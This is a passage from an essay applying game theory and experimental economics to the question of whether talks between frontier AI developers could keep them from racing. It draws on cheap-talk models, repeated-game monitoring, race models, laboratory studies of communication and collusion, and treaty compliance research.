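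But Alder can credibly say "short" or "long", which is vague but still useful. If Birch responds to "short" with two weeks of work and to "long" with eight, Alder does best to say "short" when the true need is below four weeks and "long" when it is above. Exaggerating would usually waste more of Birch's time than Alder wants. If Alder wanted Birch to waste three weeks or more, even these two messages would not be credible. The two companies can communicate more precisely when their interests match more closely, so we should expect them to warn each other freely and in detail about stolen models or biological weapons, and to be much less honest about research plans.

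Another outcome, which Farrell and Rabin call babbling, is always possible. Birch ignores whatever Alder says, so Alder may as well say anything, which gives Birch a good reason to ignore it. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The mathematics allows it, though Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

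### Two games about slowing down

A promise to slow down expresses an intention, and the listener has to judge whether the speaker will still want to carry it out when the time comes. That depends on the payoffs. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs for Alder and Birch, who each choose once, at the same time, whether to pace or to race.

| What they do | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
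|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, pacer 1 | Racer 3, pacer 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Birch paces, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Alder gains exactly 1 by racing whatever it believes about Birch, so nothing Birch says can affect its decision. Even if the two meet and agree that they would both be better off pacing, both will still race.

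In the assurance game, Alder prefers to do whatever Birch does. Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch pacing. Pacing gives Alder an average payoff of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. If Alder initially puts the chance at 50 percent, it will race, even though it would prefer that both pace. A conversation that raised its estimate to 70 percent would lead it to pace instead.

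So a lot depends on which game the developers are playing, and their public statements don't settle it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. We would expect these answers in the assurance game, but a developer in the prisoners' dilemma would give them too, because it also prefers joint pacing to joint racing and would like its rivals to pace while it decides what to do.

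People who favour racing often have the prisoners' dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents their view as a table of payoffs in which each side's best choice is to race, and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing is more dangerous and offers a smaller prize than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a developer's own interest. If this is right, developers could first use a channel to share evidence about the danger. A developer convinced that racing alone would probably cause a disaster would expect a lower payoff from doing so, and could then be in the assurance game even without a promise from the other side.

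### Why a racer would also promise to pace

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a problem with talk in games like the assurance game. Suppose Alder has already decided to race, perhaps because it doubts that Birch will ever trust it. Alder will get 3 if Birch paces and 2 if Birch races, so it will promise to pace in order to get Birch to do the same. A sincere Alder would make the same promise, so Birch can't tell from the promise whether Alder is sincere.

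Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Alder's promise is not self-signalling, unlike the honest job applicant's statement about her ability.

Birch initially thinks Alder is as likely to pace as to race. If Alder would make the promise whichever it intended, Birch should still put the chance that Alder will pace at 50 percent after hearing it, which is below the 2/3 it needs. To reach 2/3, Birch has to believe that an Alder intent on racing would make the promise at most half the time, so something would have to deter racers from promising.

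The objection is not decisive. If Alder expects Birch to believe its promise, Alder does best to keep it, because it gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. Two developers that already trust each other's promises therefore have no reason to stop. Aumann's point is that a promise alone should not persuade Birch if it already doubts Alder.

A penalty for breaking the promise could deter racing. Suppose a developer that promises to pace and then races loses 1.5 because senior researchers resign or customers leave. In the prisoners' dilemma, racing now yields 2.5 instead of 4 against a pacing rival, and 0.5 instead of 2 against a racing rival. Pacing yields 3 and 1, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The promise is then no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because making it changes the developer's payoffs. Sobel also mentions verifiable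 information, where a sender can choose only among true messages. An audited report comes close to this. A chief executive's statement can be cheap talk, a promise backed by a penalty, or verifiable information, depending on who would punish a breach and who can check the statement.

### How quickly a rival finds out

So far, Alder and Birch have chosen only once. In a repeated version of the game, they choose again every month, with the payoffs of the prisoners' dilemma. Both begin by pacing, and if either discovers that the other has raced, it races every month from then on. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

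Whether the arrangement lasts depends on two quantities. The detection lag, L, is the number of months a developer can race before its rival notices and responds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to a payoff next month relative to the same payoff this month, so a δ of 0.9 means next month's payoff is worth nine-tenths as much.

A developer that keeps pacing gets 3 every month. A developer that cheats gets 4 a month for L months and 2 a month afterwards. Pacing is at least as good when

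3 ≥ 4(1 − δ^L) + 2δ^L, which simplifies to δ^L ≥ 1/2.

Cheating gains 1 in each of the L months before detection and loses 1 in every later month, so it yields a net gain only if those first L months carry more than half of the total weight.

| Detection lag in months | Smallest discount factor that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Suppose two developers each have a discount factor of 0.8, and pacing forever is worth 15 to each. If cheating takes four months to detect, it is worth 15.9, so they cheat. If it takes three months, cheating is worth 14.9, so they pace. A channel that shortened the lag from four months to three would therefore move both developers from cheating to pacing, even though each would still rather race alone than pace together and neither has come to like or trust the other.

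The condition is harder to meet if the contest might end suddenly. If a developer's patience alone would give it a discount factor of 0.9, but each month there is a 15 percent chance that someone will win for good before the next, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. That is too low for a three-month lag. The example illustrates the concern that threats of later retaliation do little when one betrayal could decide the contest.

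Faster detection also doesn't guarantee pacing. If each developer expects the other to race, racing forever remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so they still need a way to agree on pacing. Talk can therefore help even in the prisoners' dilemma, once the developers meet repeatedly and can check on each other. Monitoring makes pacing possible, and a public exchange of promises might persuade both sides to try it. The calculation further assumes that there are no false alarms. With a trigger this harsh, a single mistaken report that Birch had raced would end the arrangement permanently.

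### When danger makes pacing last

A grim trigger is an odd threat if racing could destroy both firms. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this danger in its model. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which represents how much capability the world can handle, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one that neither firm controls.

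The state of the game consists of the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays the same or rises as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold widens. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's until a disaster strikes, which ends both firms' profits permanently.

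The first question is whether the two firms would be better off pacing together than racing. Suppose they start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and both discount the future at 10 percent a year. For simplicity, assume that the hazard above the threshold is constant and that the firms' profits grow by 5 percent a year if both race. The threshold moves at half of full speed, so their profits grow by 2.5 percent a year if both pace along it.

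If both firms pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, they are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + hazard) times that profit. With no hazard, the multiple is 20, so racing is better. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.025, or roughly a 2.5 percent chance of disaster each year. Below that, both firms do better by racing together, so there is no dilemma for a channel to solve, and a meeting would only confirm that they agree. People outside the companies might disagree strongly because they would also suffer from a disaster, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits.

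This break-even figure compares what the two firms would earn if they moved together. It doesn't show whether either arrangement would last, since each firm might do better by departing from it. Fudenberg and Koh answer that question mainly for strategies in which each firm considers only the current state. They find two cutoffs, the lower of which happens to equal the break-even hazard. The upper one depends on how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits, which can't be calculated from the joint payoffs.

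In both right-hand columns of the table below, profits grow by 5 percent a year when both firms race. Under strong rivalry, a firm's own progress adds 20 percent a year to its profits and its rival's progress subtracts 15 percent. Under weak rivalry, its own progress adds 6 percent and its rival's subtracts 1 percent.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last, strong rivalry | What can last, weak rivalry |
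|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing only | Racing only |
| 0.025 | 13.3 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 13.3 | Pacing only | Pacing only |

Only racing can last below the lower cutoff because a firm can always guarantee itself the racing payoff, and no promise from its rival could make it accept less. If the firm runs at full speed, its rival can't overtake it, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

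Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. A firm that slows down against a rival that never does gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that tries this earns 0.3396 for every unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. This small loss is enough to keep both firms racing towards a disaster they would both prefer to avoid. The region resembles the assurance game, and it is where talk seems most likely to matter. Fudenberg and Koh don't include messages in their model, so this is an inference from the fact that the firms could settle into either equilibrium. In the table, the region runs from 0.025 to 0.10 under strong rivalry but ends at 0.03 under weak rivalry.

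Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. The hazard itself produces most of the restraint that a communication channel would otherwise have to produce.

Firms have more reason to pace when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or they are more patient, and less reason when profits grow faster. In the example, the break-even hazard equals the profit growth that firms give up by pacing, so firms that expect very large profits from the next model will need to see a much larger danger before they want to slow down.

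### What happens when the best models are secret

Developers usually have better AI models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh extend their formal model to this case by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival finds out. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, that lead is three months of full-speed work when the rival discovers it, and the rival can never close the gap if both then race.

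Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is below a limit. For the strong rivalry in the table, the formula gives a limit of about 11 months when the hazard is 0.03 and 4.7 years when it is 0.05. These limits are long because the example uses slow, ordinary rates of growth. If profits, discounting and danger all ran ten times faster, the 11-month limit would fall to about one month. Pacing is most fragile when the danger is only slightly more than the firms would willingly accept.

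As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose that firms commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company. This is the most direct argument in the formal literature for a channel with access to unreleased models. However, the commitment would have no effect below the lower cutoff, and a forum that learned of new models only on the day of release would not shorten the delay.

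Faster detection can also do harm, as the same economists found in *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier. In that model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a type that will never stop. If a firm thinks this is likely, both race until disaster. If it is fairly confident that its rival is rational, the firms may both stop at once or both race forever.

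In that intermediate range, faster news about a rival means a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops first. Each firm would like to stop second, so a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. A larger improvement restores it, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to notice and follow almost at once. The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* doesn't have this problem, since its firms can restart whenever they like and lose little by slowing down first. Whether better monitoring helps therefore depends partly on whether a developer can resume quickly after a pause, which might be difficult if it has let its researchers go.

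### How much speed the contest adds

These models indicate the direction in which a channel might shift developers' conduct. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the forces behind a race. Its model covers a takeoff period, which starts when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. A disaster at any of them wipes out all three, and whoever arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

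When the three developers in the model race, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, that share drops to 0.06 percent, takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

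Racing developers are less willing to delay than developers under the common rule, because they are competing for the prize and because each counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, although the other two bear the rest. Gan measures both effects by the smallest reduction in accumulated danger that would make a developer accept a month's delay. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer requires 8.3 percent, of which 0.25 percentage points come from the wait for profits, 0.50 from ignoring the danger to others and 7.5 from the contest.

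The contest's share looks smaller when Gan compares the chances of catastrophe. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if the developers first start counting all the danger from their own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. The average over both orders is 65 percent.

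Restraint by one developer achieves little in this model. If only one developer adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the improvement from binding everyone. The other two still compete for the prize, and either can cause a catastrophe.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which asks for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Developers have the same reason to hurry as before, because the prize still goes to those who arrive early. In the model, if audits were effective enough to make every developer raise safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, each month would be less dangerous, but developers would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 53.6 percent, but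 it would be 4.1 percent if the same safety effort came with a common rule on speed.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because each developer would gain by breaking it. This follows almost directly from the game's setup, in which each developer chooses one research share at the start and keeps it throughout, so nobody can observe a rival's cheating and respond. That rules out the grim trigger that sustains pacing in the repeated game and in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan acknowledges that letting developers react to each other's leads could change the results. Regular meetings under an accord might help companies notice cheating, but this model can't show that benefit.

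Immediate publication of capability findings would slow the race in Gan's model. If every developer published this way, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger it created, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. Existing channels work differently, since developers use them to share information about threats but keep their capability research to themselves.

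All of these figures depend on scenario values. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose that share. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result.

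If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the improvement on average, and developers' disregard for the danger to others accounts for more. Below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared danger alone would make developers go faster than the race assumes. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, where the danger would presumably be higher. The calculation is much more useful as an argument that restraining one company is a poor substitute for restraining all of them than as a forecast of how many months a rule would add.

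### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Most of these arguments favour letting rivals know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using an early model of an AI race. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

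In a model where two teams consider losing to each other as bad as a disaster, and their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows its own capability, so the risk of disaster is zero. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

When all teams' capabilities are public, a leading team that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a small lead has to cut safety until its rival would gain nothing by cutting further. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams tend to be careful and weak ones take risks, which does less harm because weak teams seldom win. The worst position is that of two teams that both know they are nearly level, regardless of how capable they are.

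Even in this model, public information is sometimes safer than private information. If the teams mind losing only half as much and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the formulas give a risk of 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues point out that public information helps when the teams are on fairly good terms and cutting corners gains them a lot. A channel that reduced hostility between rivals would lower the risk in every version of their model.

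Later work narrowed the warning. In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, so a team that is slightly behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call a race decisive when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They study states competing for a military technology, but their model builds on the same choice between safety and speed.

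Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and the benefit of this outweighs the harm when rivals learn that they are level. When luck matters enough, cutting safety gives so little advantage that nobody does it, whatever they know. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is probably helpful, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

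Their result makes it harder to recommend the same channel for every stage of AI development. If AI systems start speeding up their own development, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive, and publishing exactly who is ahead might then encourage developers to make a final push. But developers would also gain most from accelerating secretly at that stage, so rivals would have the greatest need to detect it. An evaluator could perhaps tell each developer whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace without disclosing their scores. In both the 2013 model and Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, teams choose their safety once and can't respond to what they later learn, so neither can be used to test whether such a report would be enough to keep rivals from racing.

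## What experiments find when rivals are allowed to talk

Formal models predict what a calculating player would do. To see what real people do, experimenters pay them to play similar games, letting some groups talk and keeping others silent. Because the experimenter decides which groups talk, a difference in behavior between them can't arise just because cooperative people choose to talk more.

### Talk in social dilemmas

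Social dilemmas are games like the prisoners' dilemma, but with any number of players. In theory, promises make no difference when selfish people play such a game only once.

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published laboratory experiments on the prisoners' dilemma and found that players cooperated significantly more when they could communicate. The assumption of pure self-interest usually predicted their choices poorly, and it predicted the wrong direction for the effect of larger sums of money.

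A 2010 meta-analysis of 45 estimates found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If people's cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which would put the average person who could send them above about 68 percent of those who couldn't communicate. Communication also made more difference in larger groups.

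In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) studied why meeting in person increases cooperation, which rose by 56 percentage points in their experiment. They attribute roughly 74 percent of this increase, or about 41 points, to players judging whether the other person was the cooperative type and choosing accordingly. Promises and a feeling of closeness could explain at most the rest.

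If executives behave like the subjects in these experiments, a private meeting should build more trust than an exchange of essays, but only if the people who meet decide what their companies do. A chief executive who comes to trust a rival's policy chief after a long conversation has still learned little about the rival's head of research.

### Agreements with and without penalties

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated the effect of talking from the effect of punishment by letting some groups only talk, some only fine each other, and some do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) summarises the results of this line of research.

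In each round, eight players received 10 or 25 tokens each, which they could invest privately at a fixed return or put in a shared pool representing a resource such as a fishery. The pool paid well at first, but each further token lowered the return for everyone. The group gained most when it put in 36 tokens in total, and a total of x tokens earned it 1 − ((x − 36)/36)² of that maximum gain. Theory predicts that selfish players, who ignore the losses they impose on others, will put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, which earns the group only 39 percent of the maximum.

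The table gives the average results for players with 25 tokens.

| What players could do | Percentage of the best gain | Percentage left after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Fine each other | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Talk once and fine each other | 85 | 67 |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93 | 90 |

One conversation more than doubled the gain, even though the experimenters didn't enforce any agreement. Players who talked once broke their agreements 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for those who talked before every round. In the groups that could only talk, players could tell from the total that someone had taken too much, but not who, and they complained about it in the next conversation.

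Fines without talk did harm because players used them so often that the cost wiped out the benefit. Fines combined with talk worked much better, but the last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because it covers only groups that voted for fines, which may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements raised cooperation in their version of the game, but letting players punish each other with fines brought no benefit. In both sets of experiments, punishment without talk was a poor remedy, but the results differ on whether punishment is worth adding to an agreement.

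Talk might help simply because players learn which choice is best for the group. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir tested this by announcing the best joint strategy to the players. They took less from the pool in the next round and then went back to their old behaviour. So a standards body that publishes a recommended testing period may achieve little if every developer gains by ignoring it. The recommendation could still help developers who only disagree about which rule to follow.

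Talk was also less effective when players could do more damage. Groups that talked before every round reached 99 percent of the best possible gain when each player had 10 tokens, but only 73 percent when each had 25. Ostrom compares the first case to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and the second to farmers with chain saws. A developer that buys enough computing power to get far ahead in a few months is more like the farmers with chain saws.

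The players in these games were nearly identical. When other experimenters gave players unequal benefits from cooperating, most groups still reached an agreement. But most agreements put equality ahead of the largest total gain, and the groups earned far less than they could have. This is a milder version of the realist worry about relative gains. Frontier developers differ in computing power, money and customers, so they could lose much of the value of an agreement by trying to make it look fair.

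### Rival sellers

Economists have run similar experiments on markets, where cooperating means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had 168 students act as competing firms. Each market had 300 simulated customers, who each bought one unit from whichever firm charged least, up to a price of 100. Production cost nothing. The firms earned the most in total if they all charged 100 and shared the customers, but any one of them could then win every customer by charging 99.

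Each market had two, four, six or eight firms, with six markets of each size. The same firms played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each pricing decision. The first two price columns show averages that exclude the first five rounds.

| Firms | Price in silence | Price with chat | Smallest discount factor that sustains a high price |
|---|---|---|---|
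| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 0.88 |

Prices were higher with chat in all 24 markets. The last column uses the same kind of calculation as the grim trigger. If n firms share the market forever, each gets 1/n of the profit every round. A firm that undercuts the others gets the whole profit for one round and nothing afterwards, so a high price can last only if the discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n.

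This condition is the same whether or not the firms can talk. After the first 20 rounds, the chance of another round was 5/6, or about 0.83. If we treat that as the discount factor, four firms could sustain a high price, but those that didn't chat never reached one. Eight firms could not sustain a high price, but those that chatted still charged more than half the maximum. Theory identified some of the prices that selfish firms could sustain, but it poorly predicted the prices they would charge.

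Talk raised the price most in the four-firm markets, by 75.3. Two firms could partly coordinate without talking, and eight had trouble coordinating even when they could chat. There are about five main American frontier developers, close to the four at which talk had the most effect in this game, but Fonseca and Normann warn against treating four as a special number. In a different kind of market, the effect could peak at a different number of firms.

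The result also helps explain why it is hard to learn from cartels that the authorities catch. Firms that can already keep prices high without talking have less reason to risk a fine by talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, illustrated the same point with firms that chose how much to produce. Similarly, two developers that can easily follow each other's release dates in the news may have little need for a forum. Channels may therefore be more likely to exist where silent coordination fails than where coordination is easiest.

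### Which messages work

Cooper and Kühn's *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014) varied what players could say, whereas players in Fonseca and Normann's markets could type almost anything. Sellers played in pairs for two periods and then changed partners. In the first period, each earned 60 if both charged a high price, but a seller who dropped to a medium price while the other stayed high earned 114, so cheating gained 54.

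The sellers could use the second period to punish cheating. Each earned 120 if both charged a high price, 90 if both charged a medium price, and 30 if both charged a low price. Moving from high to medium prices would cost the cheater 30, less than the 54 gained by cheating, while moving to low prices would cost 90, more than the gain.

Without communication, sellers soon stopped charging high prices. When they could choose only from a limited set of messages, high prices returned for a while and then collapsed. Prices collapsed even when the set included threats, because the threatened punishments were too mild. Free chat was better at sustaining cooperation, which declined for some time after the first burst but returned to its early level by the end of the experiment.

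Sellers were best at keeping prices high when they could also chat between the two periods. Theory predicted the opposite, because sellers who could talk again would agree to forgive cheating and return to high prices, and expecting this would make them more willing to cheat in the first place. Sellers did often forgive cheats, but they also scolded them. The scolding cost no money, yet it seems to have worked as a punishment.

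Cooper and Kühn also studied the effects of particular messages. Sending a threat harsh enough to deter cheating lowered the sender's probability of cheating by an estimated 40 percent, and receiving one lowered it by 26 percent. Promising to be trustworthy lowered the sender's probability of cheating by 19 percent and had no clear effect on the receiver. Players chose their own messages, so some of those who sent threats may have been planning to cooperate anyway. The comparison between free chat and limited messages is stronger evidence because players did not choose which of the two they were given.

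A pledge that specifies how long each developer will test, but not what the others will do if one stops, omits the type of message that worked best in this experiment. Communication also works better when several parties can speak. In earlier market experiments that Fonseca and Normann review, one-sided price announcements usually lost their effect over time, whereas conversation among all the sellers could keep prices high. On this evidence, an executive's essay should have a less lasting effect than regular talks, even if every rival reads it.

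In another market experiment, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication And Market Sharing*, found that prices rose only slightly when firms exchanged hard information, meaning facts that others can verify, but rose substantially when they exchanged soft information, such as promises and plans, which others can't verify. Audits could still be useful, since AI developers might not believe each other's promises without them, but a channel that circulates only verified facts could leave its members without an agreement about what to do with them.

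### After the talking stops

Most groups in Fonseca and Normann's experiment started without chat. To test whether the effect of talking lasts, the researchers let six four-firm markets chat in the first phase but not in the second. Prices averaged 89.0 with chat and 67.0 afterwards, compared with 6.0 in four-firm markets that had not yet talked. Practice alone can't explain the difference, because prices in markets that never had chat averaged 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second.

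Much of the effect therefore lasted for 24 rounds, although prices drifted down. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the averages, because there were only six markets, their results varied a lot, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The high prices could reflect a norm among the firms, of the kind a thick institution would develop, or self-interest. Each firm could still see every price after each round and start a price war if a rival undercut it, so a selfish firm that had learned from the chat what the others expected would have had good reason to keep its price high. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would also have to hide the prices.

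Agreements were hard to repair even while firms could talk. In the four-firm markets, a price of 100 had a 95 percent chance of lasting into the next round. Once the price had fallen below 99, it had only a 9 percent chance of returning to 100 in the next round. If a developer breaks a pacing agreement to gain a few weeks on one model, the damage may therefore last longer than those few weeks, because its rivals might not return to the agreement even if it apologises and they keep meeting.

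### Simulations of an AI race

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. The games were held between September 2020 and July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. In the structured version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies.

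In each turn, every team divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree and chooses up to two policy actions, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. Unlike the students in the token and pricing experiments, the players can invent a treaty, steal a model or announce a joint project.

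Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. International agreements often appeared during play, but players had doubts about how well they would hold. Unexpected crises and weak cybersecurity could each completely change the course of a game.

These lessons come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. They are informed impressions rather than measurements of the effect of communication, because there were no games without it for comparison. The facilitators also decided the results of players' actions, so when racing ends badly in a game, the outcome partly reflects their beliefs about racing. The designers wanted both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and players who expect a lesson about danger may behave more cautiously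 than they would at work.

Organisers could turn a simulation like this into an experiment by tossing a coin before each game to decide whether the company teams could meet in private, then recording whether both companies slowed down at a dangerous stage. With 43 games split about evenly, the share of games in which both slowed down would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points between the two groups to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Talk had effects of that size in the simpler games, but a smaller effect would be easy to miss.

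### From students to developers

Random assignment deals with the selection effect because cautious people are equally likely to end up in groups that can talk and groups that can't. Any remaining imbalance comes from chance and shrinks as the number of groups grows. Fonseca and Normann mainly compared each market with itself before and after the chat began. Their firms still had no choice about when they could talk, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members applied to join.

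The experiments make it hard to defend the strongest form of the reflection view, that talk between selfish rivals never changes what they do. They are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be among developers.

One difference between these experiments and AI development is the stakes. Fonseca and Normann's students earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour. An executive deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars to lose, and the results with 10 and 25 tokens suggest that talk becomes less effective as the temptation grows. But a developer that fears a disaster also has far more to gain from cooperating than any student did.

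Developers also can't see each other as clearly as the students could. The students saw every rival's price at the end of each round, so a student who cheated had one round before the others could respond. Developers have no such display of their rivals' research speed. In a shared-pool game run by other experimenters, groups that could talk found it harder to set up rules that worked when players' view was limited.

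The students also completed 53 rounds in a single session. A developer that released a model every two months would need almost nine years to get as much practice dealing with its rivals, and the companies involved would probably change in that time.

Companies usually have lawyers who restrict what employees say to rivals. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* describes an experiment in which firms talked less openly about fixing prices when they could be punished for it. Average prices were also lower when the talk was less explicit. Lawyers might weaken a safety channel in the same way. Developers that avoid mentioning release dates or research plans, for fear of how it would look in court, may never reach an agreement clear enough to keep.

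Finally, a student who agrees to charge 100 only has to type in 100, whereas a chief executive who agrees to slow down has to persuade a board, investors, and a research staff whose best members could leave for a faster company. Other executives might therefore judge their rival's character correctly and still be wrong about what the company will do.

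## What studies of treaties, trade associations and self-regulation found

Governments and companies choose which treaties to sign and which associations to join, so studies of these choices are subject to selection effects that random assignment would avoid. But researchers have much more data on these cases than anyone has on AI, including thirty years of records on more than a hundred countries and public pollution figures for thousands of chemical plants.

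### What a high rate of compliance shows

In the early 1990s a group of scholars argued that international law worked better than realists believed, because states mostly kept the treaties they signed and rarely had to be punished into doing so. When a state did break a rule, these scholars usually blamed unclear wording, a shortage of money or staff, or economic changes beyond its government's control. They recommended help and openness instead of penalties.

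Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it showed very little. They imagine a school board member who has cut spending on music and wants to know if it did harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and her count of mistakes doesn't account for the difficulty of the music.

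Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate. They rarely spend years on one that they expect to break, so a record of compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore want to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating this either from what states were doing when they signed or from the trend before then, and admit that both estimates are crude.

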